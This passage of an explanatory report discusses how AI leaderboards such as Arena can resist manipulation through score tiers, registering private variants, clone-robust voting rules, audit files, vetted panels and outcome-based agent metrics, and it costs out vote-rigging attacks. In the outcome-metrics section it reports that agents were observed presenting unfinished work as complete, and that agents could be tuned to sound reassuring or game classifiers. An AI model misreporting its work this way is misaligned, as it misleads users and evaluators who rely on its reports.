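Tiers avoid this problem by grouping models whose scores are too close to rank reliably. The operator puts the top-scoring model in the first tier with every model that isn't clearly below it. The highest-scoring remaining model starts the second tier, and so on. Arena already calculates rank spreads but sorts its table by raw score.

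A single vote can still move a model into a different tier. The operator could require a model to qualify for a new tier for a full week before moving it, which would also make it harder to rig a bet that depends on the rankings at a single moment. The leaderboard would be less exciting, however, and several models would often share first place.

### Registering variants before the test

To deal with best-of-N selection, the operator needs developers to register each private variant before its first battle, when no one has seen its score. When a developer released a model, the operator would publish the number of variants the company had tested since its last release and, ideally, all their scores. Counting by company would stop a developer from hiding variants by assigning them to different products.

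The full scores would show how much the variants differed, so readers could correct for luck more accurately than if they knew only the number of variants. Developers would object that publishing the scores reveals their plans, and some might move their tests to private panels. Publishing after a delay would reveal less about those plans.

The operator should also rescore the released model using only votes cast after its release. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this a condition of private testing. Arena's "preliminary" label doesn't ensure this rescoring.

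Using only fresh votes delays a new model's score. At Claude Opus 5.5's early rate of about 450 votes a day, a model would need just over two days to reach 1,000 votes and 22 days to reach 10,000. It would have no public score on launch day, when its developer most wants one.

### Copies that change the ranking

Developers can also enter near-identical models publicly. Voting theorists have studied the same problem in elections, where adding similar candidates can change the winner. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a copy of a candidate never changes whether one of the copies wins or whether any particular other candidate wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) traces this condition to Tideman's work in 1987.

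Bradley–Terry doesn't satisfy the condition. When all pairs of models meet equally often, it ranks them by average win rate, so a model's rank can depend on which opponents are included. Suppose voters prefer B to A 62% of the time, A to C 80% and B to C 60%. B's average win rate is 61% and A's is 59%, so B comes first. If C's developer enters an identical copy of C, A's average rises to 66% while B's stays at about 61%. A now comes first, although voters' preferences are the same.

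*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) studies a method that avoids this. The method treats the head-to-head results as a game and assigns each model a probability, so that no rival would beat a model drawn at random with those probabilities more than half the time. The models with a positive probability form the top group. In the example, B beats both other models, so B gets all the probability with or without the copy of C. If a model in the top group has a copy, the two share its probability and the others keep theirs.

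The method doesn't produce a full ranking, and the top group can depend on who votes. On LMArena data, the top group contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khalaf and colleagues then looked for the mix of models with the best worst-case result across four language groups, and that mix contained four models.

Other rules limit the effect of copies. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that on fixed tests, two models can be compared by counting the tasks on which one at least matches the other, and no third model can change the result. A voting site could likewise compare two models using only their direct battles. But Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes per pair, and 100 battles leave a standard error of about 35 rating points.

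*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that keeps the same winner when copies of candidates enter a classical election. But errors generally increased when the researchers added eight copies to a pool of eight agents and ranked them from limited data.

Entering copies of a model has a second advantage that head-to-head rules don't remove. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, so each is another chance to rank first by luck. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

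Hays and colleagues proved that this benefit exists under Bradley–Terry even when voters behave exactly as it assumes, provided that the copied model has a realistic chance of winning and there are enough models and votes. They also simulated votes, using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. Adding one copy raised some models by seven or more places. The largest gains were in rankings such as coding and expert prompts, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair and many models with similar scores. The top models gained little because they had few places left to climb.

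Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer first ranks its own models, and the operator then sets

corrected score = the lowest fitted score among the model and all those its developer ranked above it

Suppose two copies get scores of 1508 and 1496. If the developer put the luckier copy first, the scores stay as they are. If it put the other copy first, both get 1496. The developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so on average its best score is no higher than if it had entered one model. In the simulations, the advantage from entering copies almost disappeared, even with five.

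The rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, as long as the developers' rankings weren't too poor. But a developer with a large closed model and a small open one might rank the small one first to protect its chances among open models. Hays and colleagues suggest correcting scores only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, or only within each category. A developer could also enter copies one at a time, ranking each new one first, until one did well. To prevent this, the operator would have to stop developers from changing their rankings or withdrawing models after seeing the scores.

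The correction could also help attackers. If false votes pushed a company's first-ranked model below its second, the second would lose points too. An operator would need to combine the correction with caps on accounts.

### Sampling rules and data that outsiders can check

An operator can reduce suspicion about its choices by publishing the probability of every pairing before the battles, so outsiders can check it against the record. Arena argues that its weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it uses. Weighting can correct for pairs that meet too often or too rarely, but it can't recover the results of battles that never happened.

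Arena has published its ranking code, and anyone can run it on the votes Arena releases. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share every vote behind the leaderboard, but Arena now says it releases "a fraction of the data" it collects. The archive it released in April 2026 contains the full history of its published rankings and scores, but no individual votes.

For each vote, a useful audit file would need only the two models, the result, the date, the weight and a random account number that changes every few months. It could omit the conversations, but it should include the votes that the filters removed, so that outsiders could check the filters. Publishing the file a few months late would make it less useful to attackers trying to learn which votes get past the filters. The file could also include prompts from a public pool, because they reveal little about the voter.

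*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* argues for releasing everything, so that all developers can train on the same data. This would reduce the advantage of companies that receive the most prompts, but it would also help every developer tune its models to voters' tastes. In October 2026, Arena reported that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on five million Arena votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, had moved it to second place on the live text-to-image ranking. Releasing results without conversations would give auditors most of what they need while leaving developers much less to train on.

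That experiment also shows why an operator needs an outside reviewer. Arena ran the leaderboard and also improved one of the models on it. A reviewer with access to the raw logs and the customer list could check whether the operator applied the same filters and sampling rules to everyone. Arena funds independent research through an academic programme, but a grant doesn't give researchers the access or the duty to audit Arena. The reviewer should be free to publish without the operator's approval, except for personal data and details that would help attackers.

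### An open crowd or a vetted panel

A site could avoid false accounts altogether by choosing its voters, as MedArena does with clinicians. TTS Arena's *Introduction* contrasts its open crowd with the small laboratory panels that traditionally rate synthetic speech. Arena's expert ranking, by contrast, keeps only the 5.5% of prompts that need the most expertise but doesn't vet the voters.

Panels are expensive. If each battle took two minutes and judges earned $20 an hour, 200,000 votes would cost about $133,000. A panel can also be too small to represent the public. If the gap between two models varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 50 points, the average gap across 200 judges would have a standard error of at least 3.5 points, however many battles each judge saw.

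Each corrupt judge would have far more influence than an ordinary voter. If ten judges out of 200 always voted for a model that would otherwise win half its battles, they would raise its score by 17 points. To limit this, the operator would have to assign battles at random, replace judges regularly and keep their names private.

A small expert panel may be more useful as a check on the crowd. The operator could send it a random sample of battles between the leading models, as Chiang and colleagues did with Berkeley students. A large difference between the panel's votes and the crowd's could point to false votes, but it might also mean experts notice mistakes other people miss.

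### Measuring outcomes instead of preferences

Arena's agent leaderboard relies on what happens when people give a model real work. Arena (2026) assigns a model to each session at random and measures the outcome. For each measure, it calculates

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a randomly chosen model

Because users don't pick the model, a model can't score well just by attracting people with easy tasks. The first version combined five measures:

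- whether users marked the task a success
- whether they praised the result more than they complained
- whether they accepted the model's fixes after correcting it
- how quickly the model recovered from failed shell commands (text instructions to the computer)
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

Manipulating these measures takes more work than clicking on one of two answers, but each can be gamed. People with false accounts can mark a task successful or praise the model. A developer could train its model to sound reassuring, or to stick to simple commands that rarely fail. Arena observed agents presenting unfinished work as complete, and a user who doesn't check may approve it. If a language model classifies the sessions, developers could also tune their agents to get favorable classifications.

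On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, a much clearer lead than any among the top text models. But on task completion alone it was only four points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, the overall runner-up, and eight behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from the other measures (praise, response to corrections and reliability with commands).

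Real work is also expensive to evaluate. The median coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 took an hour and cost $33.11, so 10,000 such tasks would cost more than $300,000.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs agents through existing benchmarks in one standard setup, which it validated with 21,730 runs across nine models. No users are involved, so nobody can cast a false vote, but an agent can still find leaked answers, as some did on SWE-bench. An operator could publish preferences, user-reported success and automatic checks separately, so that a strong result in one wouldn't hide a weakness in another.

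### A worked design for 40 models

Consider a chat arena that publishes a new ranking of 40 fairly similar models every three months, based only on votes from that period. Each model needs 10,000 votes, and since every vote involves two models, the arena needs 200,000 in total. The prompts come from a pool, and each prompt counts once.

Each account gets up to 20 battles, arranged so that every model appears exactly once. Abstaining uses up a battle, so an attacker can't wait for the target to appear again. Pairings are random, and all pairs meet equally often on average. Votes in battles between other models then hardly change the gap between any two models, which removes most of the benefit of voting in every battle.

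The difference between two scores has a standard error of 347 × √(2/10,000), or 4.9 points. Forty models make 780 pairs, so the operator should require a gap of four standard errors, or about 20 points, to keep the chance of even one false lead below about 5%. It should also allow for some undetected manipulation. If 100 false votes favour one model and another 100 count against its rival, the gap shifts by about seven points. The operator should therefore report only leads of at least 27 points, equivalent to winning 53.9% of direct battles.

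| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Models | 40 |
| Votes per model | 10,000 |
| Battles per account | 20, with each model once |
| Smallest lead reported | 27 points |
| False votes to erase that lead | About 810, from 405 accounts |
| False votes to create an equal lead for the other model | About 1,680, from 840 accounts |

The attacker uses each account to vote once for the trailing model and once against the leader. These counts assume that the attacker always recognises both models. One or two false votes would be enough to make the site withdraw a lead of exactly 27 points, because they would push the gap below the threshold. The site would then report a tie rather than put the wrong model ahead.

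If voters cast three or four votes each, as on Arena, the site would need 50,000 to 67,000 voters every three months, and somewhat more because of the cap. The 405 false accounts would be less than 1% of them. At a dollar each, the false accounts would cost about $400, far less than the $5,000 expected profit in Castle's example of a rigged bet. Each account would have to cost more than $12 to wipe out that profit. The site would therefore need stronger identity checks or a good way of finding linked accounts, because two false votes per account are too few for a test of individual voting records to detect.

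The 27-point rule would also have left the top four models on Arena in mid-November 2026 tied, because only 19 points separated them. To report leads as small as 15 points, the site would need 60,000 votes per model, or 1.2 million in total. Even then, it couldn't have ranked Gemini 4 Carbon above Gemini 4 Argon, because their four-point gap was smaller than the seven-point allowance for false votes.
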